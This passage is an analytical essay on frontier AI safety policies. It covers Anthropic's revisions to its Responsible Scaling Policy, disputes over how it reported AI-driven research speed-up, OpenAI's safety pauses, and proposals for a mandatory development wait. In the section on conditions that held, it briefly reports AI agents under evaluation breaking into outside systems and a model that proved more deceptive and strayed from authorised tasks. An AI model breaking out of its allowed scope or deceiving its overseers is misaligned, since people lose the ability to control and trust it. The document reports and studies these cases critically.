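Some of the changes followed lapses. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one field not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, which is plausible for models of that period. It then lengthened the interval between tests and removed the buffer. The longer interval may have been an improvement, since rushing makes tests worse, but the company had responded to a missed requirement by loosening it. The American nuclear regulator did much the same when it moved the date by which it expected a repository.

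The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The company switched the safeguards on without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the security standard so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that the biological risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards.

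*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's 186-page report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. The company had to revise its earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the gap, but during those eleven months its statements about its safeguards were more reassuring than they should have been.

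Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4 roughly two months before it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. At the time, it named some further thresholds, including two for AI that speeds up AI research, and committed to reconsidering the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. The original promise would have required it to define ASL-4 before going on.

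### The rewrite of 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The first of several reasons it gave was that the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

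Other companies and governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the US government gave priority to competition and growth. The safeguards for the higher levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said it chose not to because this would defeat the purpose.

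The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that its own is safe, for as long as it has a significant lead.
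- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. It must then match or exceed their precautions.

If even one competitor is close behind and careless, neither applies. Anthropic may then argue that its own model adds little to the risk that others already impose, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. In 2023 Anthropic had ruled out a similar argument, explaining in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

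This reasoning has some force, because if one developer stops and the others do not, the world gets the same systems slightly later, from people who take fewer precautions. But every developer can reason this way. If two companies follow the new policy and both are careful, each has to stay careful, but if both are careless, neither has to stop, even if both would prefer that everyone stopped.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, stresses that Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause without lowering any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also added regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals on which it will publicly grade itself. By April it had met two of those goals.

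Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The person who led the policy's rewrite defended it in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

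A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that if the promise had depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that down. The 2023 text mostly supports the commenter. It described a substantial loosening only "in a situation of extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition is a much weaker reason to loosen the policy.

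### The threshold for faster AI research

In 2023 Anthropic guessed that an AI system that could greatly boost AI research would belong at ASL-4. This threshold matters most for automated alignment research, which depends on such systems. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the relevant threshold, and the judgement had become more subjective than it wanted.

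Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the current threshold has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Doubling the researchers' productivity is not enough, since they might still have to wait for computing power.

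Outside reviewers questioned how Anthropic reported its position. METR had examined the section on automated research in the February risk report, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. The public August report put the speed-up at less than twofold, but according to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was consistent with its central estimate but conveyed more certainty than the company had.

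In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of the speed-up, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

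Four days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

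A condition triggered by a forecast gives people more time to prepare than one that requires proof. But Anthropic no longer has to stop at this point. Under the 2023 rules, it would have had to pause training until ASL-4 safeguards were in place, if it had kept to its early guess about that level. The February policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold: ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. It has to delay a model only in the two situations above, and OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher by March 2028 makes it hard to show that no competitor will soon catch up.

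### Conditions that held

In July 2026 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into outside systems, which shows that the hazard can cause harm while people wait for a solution. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring. In this case the company kept its stated commitment to slow or stop if it could not make its systems safe enough.

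A second restriction affected only one group of models. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of processors training and testing Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers gave 17.2% more to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction may have made work on Astra safer, but these figures imply that it reduced the total used for training and experiments by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that when a company restricts one use of computing power, the power will naturally shift to other uses.

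In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. Giving up a flagship release a few weeks beforehand is expensive, so the standards clearly had some effect on the company's decisions.

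OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The short delay could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, or that the new model did better on the tests without being much more trustworthy. The condition applied to release, but automated alignment research happens mostly inside the company, where a model can do a lot of work on its successors before any customer uses it.

### A compulsory wait

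Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own leads naturally to a rule that applies to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require the leading AI developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into the company. The government would be able to block dangerous training. A developer that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down unless they do too.

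David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry gets the rules that suit it, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Anthropic would benefit from a law that made its competitors wait whenever it did, and a large company can pay for risk assessments more easily than a new one. But the waiting period would fall mainly on companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic. The plan may be right even if Anthropic benefits from it, and the better test is whether the wait is long enough to be useful.

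Suppose a developer used to need 12 months to build a much stronger model and now needs six, because AI does some of the work. A 90-day wait raises the total to about nine months, which cancels half of the speed-up. It cancels less if people can prepare the next model during the wait. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so it would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Finland's nuclear regulator took more than four years to review Posiva's last application.

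Amodei proposes a wait of about three months at most, and people who want a longer halt doubt that alignment will be ready by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose plan allows a pause to last until people have solved alignment, does not expect them to solve it in that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects that AI which rapidly improves itself would probably kill everyone. If that is even roughly right, three months is a very short wait to ask for. He adds that governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop.

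A halt until someone solves alignment requires a definition of "solved". Sweden's demand for "absolutely safe" storage held up two finished reactors, and officials then decided what the phrase meant while under pressure to start them. A fixed wait avoids that dispute, but it ends on schedule whatever the tests have found. Under Amodei's plan, the government could still block the next round of training, so the outcome would depend on whether officials were willing to use that power.

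### Who may change a condition, and who judges it

The nuclear rules and the AI companies' conditions differ most clearly in who controls them.

| Condition | Who may change it | Who judges whether it is met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden's Stipulation Act, 1977 | Parliament | The government, with advice from its nuclear inspectorate |
| The American prediction of a repository, 1984 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, subject to the courts | The same agency, subject to the courts |
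| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's leaders |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Its board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer |
| Amodei's proposal, 2026 | Legislators | The government, with help from outside testers |

Anthropic has given outsiders a larger role since February. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who may publish their disagreements. But the reviewers cannot stop a model, and Mowshowitz notes that the company's founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

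The American regulator also wrote, revised and judged its own prediction. But it did not earn money from the activity it licensed, as an AI company does from its models, and a court could annul its findings, as one did in 2012. Anthropic needed no outside approval to withdraw its promise to pause. Swedish reactor owners eventually won the argument that their evidence was good enough, but they could not rewrite the Act while their reactors stood idle.
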